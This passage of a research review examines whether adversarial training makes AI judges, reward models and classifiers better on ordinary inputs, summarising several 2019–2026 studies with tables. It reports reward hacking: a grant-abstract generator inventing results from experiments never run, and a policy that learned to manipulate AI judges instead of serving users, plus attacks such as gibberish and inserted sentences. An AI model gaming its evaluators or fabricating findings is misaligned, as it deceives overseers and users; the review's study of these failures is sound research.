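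On other questions, the same objective could teach a judge to reject good answers. In a number puzzle with several valid solutions, a correct solution that doesn't resemble the references still counts as generated. A judge of contract advice trained this way might mark down a correct paragraph because lawyers would have phrased it differently.

For their hardest task, writing abstracts for American medical research grants from a title alone, Bou and colleagues also trained the judge on stored outputs from earlier in the run. A judge trained only on the latest outputs can lose the ability to detect old tricks, which the generator may then use again. The judge's accuracy on current abstracts repeatedly fell as the generator found new ways to pass and recovered as the judge adapted, while its accuracy on stored abstracts stayed high. This shows that the judge could still detect the old tricks,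 but it isn't evidence of transfer, since the stored abstracts came from the same generator and were part of the judge's training. Bou and colleagues report the judge's accuracy only on outputs of that generator.

Outside readers who had or were studying for biomedical doctorates saw a real and a generated abstract side by side, and in 55 percent of cases they picked the real one as the fake. The judge had evidently responded to features that experts also associate with real proposals. But the generator had only a title to work from, and its later abstracts cited preliminary findings from experiments that had never taken place. The judge had learned to reward abstracts that looked like sound proposals, and the invented results helped them look that way.

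## Do adversarially trained reward models score ordinary responses better?

Reward models can test the claim about ordinary questions more directly than debates can, because they already score single responses that nobody wrote to mislead them. An experimenter can train one copy on people's preferences alone and another on the same preferences plus adversarial examples, then compare the two on ordinary responses. Researchers published several such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. In most of them, adversarial training raised or lowered accuracy on ordinary responses by no more than a point or two, but it made the reward model harder to exploit.

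### The loss, and where adversarial examples enter it

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Let R(x, y) be its score for response y to prompt x, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Training minimises the average of

L = −ln σ[R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)]

The reward model has the same training objective as the verifiers in the prover-verifier game, except that human preferences replace known answers. The loss is about 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other response, and about 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower.

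The simplest way to add an adversarial example is as a new pair, with the misleading response as the rejected one. These pairs affect training strongly because the model initially ranks them wrongly. Training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to σ(−m), where m is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's, so the push is about 20 times as strong for a pair the model gets wrong by 3 points as for one it gets right by 3 points. At first, a thousand such adversarial pairs can affect training as much as 20,000 ordinary ones.

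The other way is to keep the original pairs and add a penalty. If y′ is a copy of y with typing errors or an irrelevant sentence, the penalty is

w × max(0, R(x, y′) − R(x, y))²

where w sets the strength of the training. The penalty is zero unless the altered copy outscores the original. Nobody has to judge which response is better, since the method assumes only that damage shouldn't improve a response.

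Both formulas depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 points to every score wouldn't affect either one. A reward model therefore can't improve its accuracy on pairs just by lowering every score by the same amount, which makes these results easier to interpret than those of judges that accept or reject. But accuracy on pairs doesn't show how high a single paragraph of advice must score before the cleaning company should trust it.

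### Responses on which two reward models disagree

At NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, developed a method called Adv-RM, which trains a policy to find responses that one reward model rates highly and another rates poorly. R₁ is the model under attack, R₂ is the second model, and T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to an ordinary model's responses to the prompt. The attacking policy earns

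R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T(x), and R₁ − C otherwise

where C is a constant that makes the second case always worse. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. Once a response had passed the threshold, the policy therefore gained far more by displeasing R₂ than by pleasing R₁ further.

The policy's successful attacks on three published reward models included responses that merely repeated the prompt, had no punctuation or contained gibberish in the middle. An office assistant would rarely make such mistakes, so training on them may do little to help a reward model score ordinary answers.

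Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an above-average response from the ordinary model and labeled the ordinary model's response as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the human preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

These labels came from disagreement between the reward models, and no person checked them. In a simulation where a larger reward model supplied the "true" scores, disagreement correlated with quality at −0.70 for the attacking policy's responses but only −0.05 for the ordinary model's. The method is therefore good at finding strange failures in extreme responses but nearly useless for finding the reward model's everyday mistakes.

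The new reward model helped most when it was used to train policies. Training could run about three times as long before reward hacking set in, or two to three times as long in the experiments with real human preferences. The best policy reached during training was only slightly better than with an ordinary reward model. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting, since the examples were not very diverse. The procedure took three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

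The researchers measured accuracy on ordinary responses using RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Overall accuracy rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, a gain small enough that it could easily be chance. Accuracy rose on difficult chat pairs (61.2 to 64.0) and reasoning (89.4 to 90.7), but fell on easier chat pairs (97.2 to 96.1) and slightly on safety (85.4 to 85.1). The researchers also used RewardBench scores to decide which version of a reward model to keep, so the benchmark was not a fully independent test.

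### Repairing a reward model's own mistakes

Adv-RM adds only bad responses that scored too well to the training data. The method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) also adds good responses that scored too badly, which are like right answers that a suspicious judge rejects. A language model rewrites responses from the training set one word at a time, choosing likely next words that push the reward model's score in the wrong direction. The researchers keep the rewrites that reverse the correct ranking and retrain the reward model on them with the ranking corrected.

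The retrained models held up better on average when the researchers padded, repeated or misspelled parts of the test responses, though slightly worse when they capitalised harmful words. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other. Neither dataset showed a gain, but the drops amount to only about three and nine extra errors out of 512 pairs each, too few to establish a real loss.

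Mixing in ordinary data may prevent such losses. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues at Amazon (2026) repaired a reward model that had been giving high scores to harmful responses, then used it to train a language model. They report that the language model became substantially safer and kept its general capabilities. But to prevent a loss of ability and over-correction, they had added general helpfulness examples and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse to the repair data, so their result doesn't show what the adversarial examples would have done alone.

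### Measuring resistance and ordinary accuracy together

The fullest comparison is in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) of the University of Waterloo. They trained reward models, retrievers and rerankers, all of which score text. Search engines use retrievers and rerankers to judge how relevant a passage is to a query. A retriever converts the query and the passage into separate lists of numbers and compares the lists, while a reranker processes the two texts together.

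They tried five kinds of training at several strengths:

- *Typing errors* adds random changes to letters and words.
- *Token swaps* replaces the words or word fragments that the model's own gradients suggest would raise the score most.
- *Embedding shifts* slightly changes the numbers that represent each word inside the model, in the direction that increases the loss.
- *Inserted sentences* adds an unrelated sentence to the text.
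- *Paraphrases* trains the model to give similar scores to two wordings of the same text.

A combined version used all of these except paraphrases. The table shows results for reward models with 3 billion parameters at medium strength. Ordinary accuracy is the average score on two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE, a set of human preferences. The last three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded.

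| Adversarial training | Ordinary accuracy | Loss on ordinary held-out pairs | Typing errors | Token swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0.184 | 93.3% | 95.3% | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 63.0% | 0.174 | 67.0% | 88.0% | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 63.2% | 0.176 | 73.7% | 68.3% | 2.04% |
| Embedding shifts | 63.3% | 0.174 | 89.0% | 92.7% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 63.4% | 0.173 | 85.0% | 92.0% | 0.03% |
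| Paraphrases | 62.7% | 0.171 | 92.7% | 94.0% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.9% | 0.177 | 62.7% | 64.7% | 0.03% |

The adversarially trained copies of the reward model were no more accurate than the ordinary copy. All the copies learned from the same human preferences, and a program produced the altered text, so this is one of the closest available tests of the claim about ordinary questions. However, typing errors and stray sentences are very different from a debater's argument for a false answer.

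The loss on ordinary held-out pairs did fall, but loss can fall without the model ranking more pairs correctly. A pair ranked wrongly by 3 points adds a loss of 3.05, and one ranked wrongly by 1 point adds 1.31, but each counts as one error. A model that makes the same errors by smaller margins therefore has a lower loss and the same accuracy. The held-out pairs also came from the same collections as the training data, unlike the benchmarks. Training on paraphrases gave both the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy.

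Part of the fall in loss also comes from how Tamber and colleagues chose their settings. They aimed for medium strength to be the setting with the lowest held-out loss, and for the weaker and stronger settings to still beat ordinary training. Choosing from several settings in this way was likely to produce a small improvement. The combined method is better evidence because it reused settings chosen for the separate methods.

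The results were better still for the larger reward model, which has 8 billion parameters. The researchers reused the adversarial training strengths they had tuned on the smaller model. At medium strength, the larger model's accuracy was 67.8 percent, against 66.9 with no adversarial training, and its loss fell from 0.157 to 0.154. At high strength, the accuracy gain shrank to 0.2 points and the loss was 0.158, slightly worse than with no adversarial training. This is a hint that a moderate amount of adversarial training can help on ordinary responses and that more of it stops helping, but the evidence comes from one model of each kind.

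Adversarial training mostly improved retrievers and rerankers. Tamber and colleagues measured how well each model ordered its top ten results across 12 datasets. Retrievers averaged 57.0 without adversarial training and between 56.8 and 58.1 with it. Rerankers averaged 61.5 without it and between 61.5 and 62.4 with it. Reward models may have failed to improve because their benchmarks are unreliable, a problem the researchers mention, or because people disagree more about which response they prefer than about whether a passage answers a query.

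Embedding shifts produced the lowest loss for both retrievers and rerankers. No opponent could type the shifted inputs, because they don't correspond to real words. The improvement therefore probably came from making the model less sensitive to tiny changes in general, not from teaching it to recognise an opponent's tricks.

### Why resistance to one trick often stops there

Resistance to one kind of manipulation often did not carry over to another. Rerankers trained on typing errors were slightly easier to mislead with an inserted sentence, which raised a relevant passage's score 23.0 percent of the time, up from 21.1 percent. Training on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2 percent, but attacks with typing errors then succeeded slightly more often.

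The penalty in the loss probably explains much of this. It drops to zero once the altered copies stop outscoring the originals, so training doesn't push the model to learn more than that requires. For typing errors, the model only has to learn to score scrambled text lower. That doesn't help with an inserted advertisement, which is correctly spelled and leaves the good text around it intact, so the model has to learn that irrelevant material makes a passage worse. Reward models were a partial exception, since the table shows that training them on inserted sentences also gave them some resistance to typing errors and token swaps.

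The combined training also did little to stop an attack in which a language model suggests replacement words that fit the context. The altered text reads more naturally than text from the other word-level attacks. The attack succeeded on 99.3 percent of responses when the reward model had no adversarial training and on 97.0 percent when it had the combined training. The average number of edits needed rose from 49 to 83, a much smaller increase than for the attack using typing errors, where it rose from 98 to 276. A false sentence about clause 12 in otherwise fluent advice looks more like these word substitutions than like scrambled letters, so the training gave the least protection against the kind of manipulation that matters most for ordinary questions.

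### No better on a test, but better as a training reward

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, whereas training moves a policy towards responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, 2026) found that the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 gave higher scores to gibberish found by optimisation than to good reference answers.

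The standard RLHF objective shows how much a rare error can matter. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the policy's drift from its starting point. The policy that does this best gives each response a probability proportional to

p₀(y | x) × exp[R(x, y)/β]

where p₀ is the starting probability. Suppose the policy initially writes a certain kind of bad response once in 10,000 tries, the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above everything else, and β is 0.1. The exponential multiplies its odds by about 22,000, so bad responses end up as 69 percent of the policy's output. If adversarial training halves the mistaken lead to 0.5 points, their share is only 1.5 percent. A benchmark with 2,000 pairs would probably contain no response of this kind, so the two reward models could have identical accuracy.

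Tamber and colleagues found a similar but much smaller difference. They used their 8-billion-parameter reward models to train policies from Llama 3.1 8B, then compared the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts from two benchmarks, WildBench and Arena-Hard. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, judged each pair of responses in both orders. The table shows how policies trained with the combined reward models did against those trained with the ordinary one.

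| Strength of adversarial training | Drift penalty (β) | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

The leads of 4 to 7 points are modest but statistically significant. The policies also tended to drift less from their starting point, as expected if they had found fewer errors to exploit. The high-strength results are the most informative, because that reward model had almost the same accuracy as the ordinary one and slightly worse loss, yet its policies did about as well as those from the medium-strength model. A developer comparing reward models by benchmark scores would have had little reason to choose the high-strength one.

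An office assistant trained with an adversarially trained reward model may therefore learn fewer bad habits. But these experiments give little reason to expect the reward model to catch more mistakes by an assistant that wasn't trained with it.

### Winning over an AI judge

A judge isn't necessarily sound just because the policies it trains win high scores from other judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where assuming so would be badly wrong. Researchers at Meta and Yale treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. They then trained policies with each judge and had the gold-standard model rate the results.

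The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold standard on a static test, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | What happened to policies trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| The same, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion parameters, learned to reason by trial and error | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
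| 4 billion parameters, also learned from the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores from the gold standard |
| 8 billion parameters, also learned from the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | High scores from the gold standard |

Agreement on the static test did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while one of the two successful judges had nearly the lowest agreement.

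However, when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the highest-scoring policies, they found that it had learned to manipulate the judge instead of doing what users asked. Warnings in the gold-standard judge's instructions did not solve the problem, and the manipulation also worked on a judge the policy had never trained against. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, this small policy beat the comparison model about 90 percent of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. By training against the better judges, the policy had apparently learned to exploit errors that those judges shared with other AI judges.

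None of these judges had adversarial training, so the study doesn't show whether such training would prevent the manipulation. But it weakens any evidence based on AI judges' verdicts, including the win rates from Tamber and colleagues and the policy results for Adv-RM with real preferences, where two language models and another reward model did the rating.

Manipulation on that scale is less likely in the Waterloo experiment. The policies that deceived the gold standard were trained without a drift penalty, and their scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 training steps. Tamber and colleagues used a penalty and trained for roughly 640 steps, and the winning policies drifted less than the losing ones. But even a slight shift towards traits that AI judges score highly regardless of quality could produce a lead of 4 to 7 points. Blind ratings by people, or tasks with answers that a program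 can check, would show whether the policies had improved.

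## Does adversarially written training data beat ordinary data on ordinary tests?

In the reward-model experiments, programs and models wrote the adversarial text, and much of it was scrambled words or stray sentences. People can write subtler adversarial examples. In adversarial data collection, a person writes a question or statement, a model responds immediately, and the person earns a point or a bonus if the model is wrong. Researchers then train a new model on what the person wrote, sometimes keeping only the examples that fooled the first model. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups compared models trained this way with copies trained on examples that people wrote without trying to fool a model.

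Training a model on adversarially written data is a close analogue of training a judge on misleading arguments. The writer looks for questions the model gets wrong, much as a debater looks for arguments that mislead the judge, and the researchers know the right answers. Some of the studies also gave the adversarially trained and ordinarily trained copies of the model the same number of examples, and tested both on material not written to mislead a model. But no opponent argues for the wrong answer in these experiments, and the models only pick out answers in a passage or classify sentences. The models are also tiny by current standards, with a few hundred million parameters at most, so the results are best treated as historical evidence.

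### A filter for offensive messages

In an early case, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained a classifier to flag offensive messages (*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, 2019). The classifier is a simple judge, since it accepts or rejects a single piece of text. They trained the first version on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Paid writers then tried to write offensive messages that it would pass as safe. After collecting 1,000 messages that got through, the researchers retrained the classifier and asked writers to beat both the new version and the original. They ran three rounds and also collected 3,000 offensive messages from writers who had no model to beat.

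The writers' job got harder, and their average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. Their messages contained far fewer obscenities than the ordinary ones, but more negation, more figurative language and more remarks that only a reader with some knowledge of the world would find offensive. The classifier trained for three rounds caught 65 percent of new messages of this kind, while the copy trained on ordinary messages caught 29 percent.

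The result was different on ordinary Wikipedia comments. The table converts the published rates into counts for 1,000 comments. It assumes that 100 of them are offensive, which is about the share in the test data.

| Training added to the Wikipedia comments | Offensive comments caught (of 100) | Safe comments wrongly flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 14 |
| Three rounds of ordinary messages | 82 | 18 |
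| One adversarial round | 84 | 23 |
| Two adversarial rounds | 85 | 31 |
| Three adversarial rounds | 86 | 35 |

With each adversarial round, the classifier caught slightly more offensive comments and flagged many more safe ones, mostly because its threshold changed. Under the equal-variance model, the ability to tell offensive comments from safe ones (d′) is about 3.0 for the copy trained on ordinary messages and 2.9 for the one trained on three adversarial rounds. Dinan and colleagues adjusted each classifier's threshold after training, using held-out examples of the kind it had trained on. The adversarial copy's threshold therefore suited adversarial messages, and resetting it on ordinary comments would probably have removed most of the extra false alarms.

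The training examples also encouraged the classifier to label messages as offensive, because writers submitted only offensive messages that looked safe and nobody searched for safe messages that looked offensive. The safe examples added to each round came from friendly small talk between strangers, which has little in common with arguments between Wikipedia editors over an article. A judge of contract advice would face the same problem if it were trained on wrong answers that sound right but never on right answers that sound wrong.

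### A randomised comparison

In the 2019 study, the ordinary and adversarial writers may have been different kinds of people. Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, a language model from Google, another tried to fool a slightly better model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model to fool. All three groups saw passages from the same pool, the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, and wrote five questions about each, highlighting the answers in the text. Writers earned $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and collected more than 150,000 questions.

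The researchers then built matched training sets. They took the passages for which at least one question had fooled the model, and drew the same number of questions per passage in three ways:

- *fooled*: the questions that fooled the model
- *random adversarial*: questions from the same writers, drawn at random whether or not they fooled the model
- *ordinary*: questions from the writers without a model, drawn at random

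When BERT was the target, each set had about 11,300 training questions. The researchers trained BERT, ELECTRA and a third model, RoBERTa, ten times each on every set.

Adversarial training data usually helped on test questions that other writers had written to fool a model. RoBERTa trained on the *fooled* set answered 30.2 percent of questions written against BERT exactly right, compared with 20.0 percent after ordinary training. On questions written against RoBERTa itself, it scored 21.9 percent, compared with 12.8 percent after ordinary training. The advantage was less reliable for other models. On the easiest of the three adversarial tests, BERT scored 25.1 percent after training on the *fooled* set and 30.1 percent after ordinary training.

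Adversarial tests also have weaknesses. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found signs that such tests are unusually hard for the particular model the writers were trying to fool. They also studied tests made by removing the examples a model finds easy, and found that people disagree about the labels of a disproportionate number of the remaining examples. Higher scores on tests like these may partly reflect better guesses about disputed cases.

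The more relevant test for ordinary use is a collection of 12 question-answering datasets that draws on material such as biomedical articles, news, textbooks and trivia. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged from the published scores for all 12 datasets. The writers were trying to fool the model BERT.

| Model trained | Fooled | Random adversarial | Ordinary |
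|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| ELECTRA | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| RoBERTa | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Ordinary data gave better results in every row. For BERT, its advantage over adversarial data was statistically significant on nine of the 12 datasets and exceeded 10 points on six of them. On the biomedical questions, BERT scored 35.1 percent after ordinary training and 23.5 percent after training on the *fooled* set. The clearest exception was DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic, where RoBERTa gained almost 14 points from the random adversarial questions. DROP is itself an adversarial test, because its writers also worked against a model.

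Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Training on a random sample of the same writers' adversarial questions lowered scores by 1 to 3 points on average, while training on only those that fooled the model lowered them by 6 to 10. The losses were smaller when writers worked against ELECTRA. In that case, RoBERTa lost about 2 points with the questions that fooled ELECTRA and less than 1 with the random sample.

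A likely explanation is that writers who wanted the bonus asked for dates and names less often, perhaps because BERT was good at finding them. In held-out samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary writers' questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. A model trained on the *fooled* set therefore got little practice with a very common kind of question. CriticGPT became similarly narrow after training mostly on planted bugs.

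Mixing in ordinary data helped only partly. Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to each training set. For RoBERTa, training on the random adversarial questions then lowered scores by an average of 0.7 points instead of 1.3, but training on the *fooled* questions still lowered them by 5.5 points, compared with 5.9 before. Models trained on the different mixtures all did about equally well on new questions from the same source as the added data, so a developer who tested only on that source would have missed the loss.

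### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected their data in a single round against fixed models. Writers who find a weakness in a fixed model can keep exploiting it. If researchers retrain the model after every round, old tricks stop earning a bonus and the writers have to find new ones. Over many rounds, their examples might cover most of the ways a model can go wrong.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with 20 rounds. It used natural language inference, which is closer to judging than question answering is. The model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement definitely follows. Deciding whether the cleaning contract lets the company leave on sixty days' notice is the same kind of problem.

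To make 20 rounds affordable, the researchers used only ten passages, all from old books on Project Gutenberg, on subjects including the physics of sound, yellow fever experiments and the life of Michael Faraday. In each round, writers produced 550 statements under each of three conditions: with no model, against a fixed model, and against a model retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels without seeing the writer's answer. The final sets contained 7,684 ordinary statements, 7,102 written against the fixed model and 6,911 written against the retrained one.

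The test set was built to test ordinary use. Three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the ten passages without a model in the loop, and 979 passed a check by other readers. The statements were meant to be challenging, so they were probably harder than what an everyday user would write, but nobody selected them because a model got them wrong.

After four rounds, ordinary data was still ahead. Its benefit then levelled off while adversarial data kept helping. By round 20, training on data written against a model that was retrained between rounds led to 26 percent fewer errors than training on ordinary data. The best model reached 84.4 percent accuracy, which implies roughly 79 percent for ordinary data. People scored 93.2 percent. Data written against a fixed model came second and also beat ordinary data significantly, so retraining between rounds accounts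 for only part of the gain.

Training on the adversarial data gave better results with fewer examples, although each example cost about twice as much to collect. Wallace and colleagues still consider it the better value, because by the later rounds additional ordinary examples were adding little. The statements written against the changing model were longer, used a wider range of word combinations and grew more grammatically complex from round to round. They also contained fewer shortcuts for a model to learn. A model given only the statement, without the passage, could guess the label 69.7 percent of the time in the changing-model data, compared with 75.4 percent in the ordinary data.

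A judge would need this improvement to extend to new documents, and there is no sign that it did. Wallace and colleagues tried the final models on two existing datasets with other passages. One covers a variety of genres, and the other, HANS, tests whether models wrongly assume that a statement follows from a passage because it repeats the passage's words. On both, all three models did about as well as each other and the model they had started from. The result on HANS is especially disappointing because the adversarial data contained fewer examples that reward this assumption.

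The models had around 700 training statements per passage, so they could learn a great deal about the ten texts. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage, spread over 3,400 passages. The 20-round result is therefore good evidence about a judge that will keep answering questions about the same few documents, such as the cleaning company's own contracts, but little evidence about one that reads a new contract every day.

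### A small loss and a large gain

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) report results in *Models in the Loop* that are harder to reconcile with the randomised study. They also assigned writers at random and had them write questions about Wikipedia passages, but collected only 2,000 training questions under each condition. The table shows how much a model's answers overlapped with the reference answers, where 100 is perfect. SQuAD is a standard set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages without trying to beat a model. The 12 datasets are the same ones as before.

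| Training data | SQuAD | Average of 12 datasets | Questions written against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7 | 52.0 | 28.3 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 | 58.8 | 34.2 |
| Ordinary, plus 2,000 SQuAD questions | 88.9 | 56.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial, plus 2,000 SQuAD questions | 89.3 | 60.1 | 34.1 |

Models trained on adversarial data scored 0.7 points lower on SQuAD, the most standard of the tests, than models trained on ordinary data. Adding SQuAD questions to both training sets removed that gap. Mixing worked better here than in the randomised study, but this was an easy case because the added questions came from the same source as the test.

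The large gain on the 12 datasets contradicts the earlier finding. Adversarial data did better on every one, even without the added SQuAD questions. More than two-fifths of the total gain came from two datasets, DROP and a set of search-engine results on which the copy trained on ordinary data did very badly. But the average over the other ten still rose by almost 5 points.

### Whether the findings conflict

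The results disagree partly because the researchers defined adversarial data differently. In the randomised study, the *fooled* set contained only questions that the target model got wrong. Bartolo and colleagues used a much stronger target and kept every valid question, and only 1.86 percent of those questions fooled it. Their adversarial set therefore consists almost entirely of questions that were meant to be difficult but that a capable model could answer. This makes it similar to the random adversarial questions, which did little harm in the randomised study.

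Another of their experiments supports the view that trying to fool the model matters more than succeeding. They gave some writers a second model that suggested questions the target was likely to get wrong. Writers with these suggestions and no incentive to beat the target fooled it with 4.02 percent of their questions, more than twice the rate of the unaided adversarial writers. But models trained on their questions averaged only 54.3 on the 12 datasets, compared with 58.8 for models trained on the unaided adversarial writers' questions. Kaushik and colleagues had also concluded that the attempt might matter more than the outcome.

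This explains why Bartolo and colleagues found no large loss, but not why they found a gain. They suggest that adversarial data helps most when there is little of it, because the examples are more varied. But Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary data did better when the training sets were small. The gain may also be partly due to chance, because Bartolo and colleagues report only one score for each condition, and repeated runs in the randomised study show that identical training on the same data can produce scores several points apart. The randomised study is stronger evidence about varied tests because it used larger training sets and ran each comparison ten times.

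The results agree on some points that should matter for a judge. Training it only on examples that mislead it is risky, because this leaves out common cases it still needs to practise. Repeated rounds can help on ordinary questions if the examples cover the subject densely, but even 20 rounds brought no measurable gain on other texts. Mixing in ordinary data limits the damage but doesn't guarantee a benefit. The offensive-message classifier became more suspicious even though its training always included ordinary comments.

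It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large language models. The advantage of adversarial data may shrink when the model being trained is not the one the writers tried to fool. When Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on their final datasets, it made 16 percent fewer errors with the changing-model data than with ordinary data, compared with 26 percent fewer for the original model. Stronger models also make the method more time-consuming. Even in 2021, unaided adversarial writers needed about 80 minutes for each valid question that fooled the model Bartolo and colleagues targeted.

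In later work, models have often written the adversarial examples, as in the reward-model experiments of 2025 and 2026. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), which concerns training language models to refuse harmful requests, argues that small, fixed datasets cover too little of the variety of language, so a trained model may still comply when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it. This is similar to the argument for repeated rounds. The paper proposes sampling a wide range of prompts from a generative model during training. This addresses the lack of diversity that limited the early datasets, but for requests that a model should refuse, which have no ordinary answer to judge as right or wrong.

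## How well do trained judges cope with new questions and new answering models?

A judge trained on debates may do worse on ordinary answers than on debates, but that alone wouldn't show that the debates were poor training data. Fine-tuned judges often lose accuracy when their inputs change, even if their training data wasn't written to mislead them. The new inputs may also be harder. Before blaming the debates, a developer needs to know how much accuracy a judge loses under an ordinary distribution shift.

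In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce AI Research measured how well trained judges cope with new questions and new answering models. They trained judges on responses from one group of language models and tested them on responses from another. None of the training was adversarial.

### Separating new questions from new responses

Each judge saw a question and two responses, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. Singh and colleagues treat this input, X, as one draw from a distribution of questions, Q, and two from a distribution of responses, R:

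X = Q × R × R

Q changes if the cleaning company starts asking about leases, and R changes if it switches to a newer assistant. The researchers varied one at a time so they could measure how much each change hurt the judge's performance.

The researchers used two datasets with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law and philosophy. Nine language models answered each question 20 times. On the mathematics problems, four models got 17 to 26 percent of their answers right, and the other five got 42 to 50 percent right. The better group was mostly newer, so the researchers used it to stand in for future models. These five models date from September 2024 to March 2025, so today's judges face much stronger models.

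Both responses in a pair came from the same model. Otherwise the judge could have learned to recognise the better model's style instead of the right answer. The tests on older and newer models also used the same questions.

The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B) on verdicts and explanations that GPT-4o wrote. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge imitates explanations that reach the right verdict. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to make those explanations more likely than ones that reach the wrong verdict. A third method combines the two. Each judge trained on about 70,000 pairs for mathematics or 10,000 for MMLU-Pro.

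A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right response in both orders, so a judge guessing at random would score about 25 percent.

### What a new generation of models costs a judge

The table averages the published scores across base models and training methods. The judges had not trained on any of the test questions. The mathematics columns cover all three base models, and the MMLU-Pro columns cover Ministral and Mistral.

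| Judge | Mathematics, older models | Mathematics, newer models | MMLU-Pro, older models | MMLU-Pro, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Trained on older models' responses | 54.5% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| Trained on newer models' responses | 53.4% | 55.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% |

Judges trained on older models' mathematics scored an average of 3.6 points lower on newer models' mathematics than on older models'. Untrained judges lost 3.5 points too, so nearly all of the drop came from harder material. Training on older responses improved accuracy by 19.4 points on older responses and 19.3 on newer ones, so its benefit carried over almost entirely. Singh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current training methods don't produce judges that generalise reliably to newer models, because every judge trained on older responses lost accuracy on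 newer ones.

Judges were still better at judging newer responses when trained on newer responses rather than older ones. On mathematics, the advantage averaged 4.1 points, ranging from 0.3 (Llama with supervised fine-tuning) to 7.6 (Ministral with the combined method). On MMLU-Pro, it averaged 2.7 points. In both subjects, a judge trained on older responses missed about a sixth of the improvement it would have gained from training on newer ones.

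The drop in score was smaller when judges trained on newer models' responses were tested on older models' responses. In mathematics, they scored 1.1 points below judges trained on older responses, and on MMLU-Pro they scored 0.7 points above them. Individual results varied more widely than these averages, and with about 2,500 pairs in each test, a difference of a point or two in any single comparison could be due to chance.

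A loss of about a sixth of the improvement is a useful baseline, but it comes from a mild shift in which the questions, the format and the task all stayed the same. Moving a judge from debates to single answers changes far more, so the judge would probably lose more than a sixth of its improvement even if debates were perfectly good training data.

### Why newer responses may have taught more

Singh and colleagues did not test why training on newer models transferred so well to older ones. Harder questions are an unlikely reason, because the researchers matched the questions in the two sets.

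The wrong responses may have been harder to spot. A strong model's wrong solution may contain one bad step in otherwise sound work, so a judge has to check the steps to find it. Checking steps also exposes cruder mistakes. But a judge trained on crude mistakes can often rely on surface signs such as muddled reasoning, which may be missing from a stronger model's errors.

The labels may also have been better. As in the mathematics debates, they depend only on the final answer, and a weak model is more likely to reach the right answer through bad reasoning or luck, especially on multiple-choice questions. This would help explain why training on newer responses gave better results on MMLU-Pro, even on older responses.

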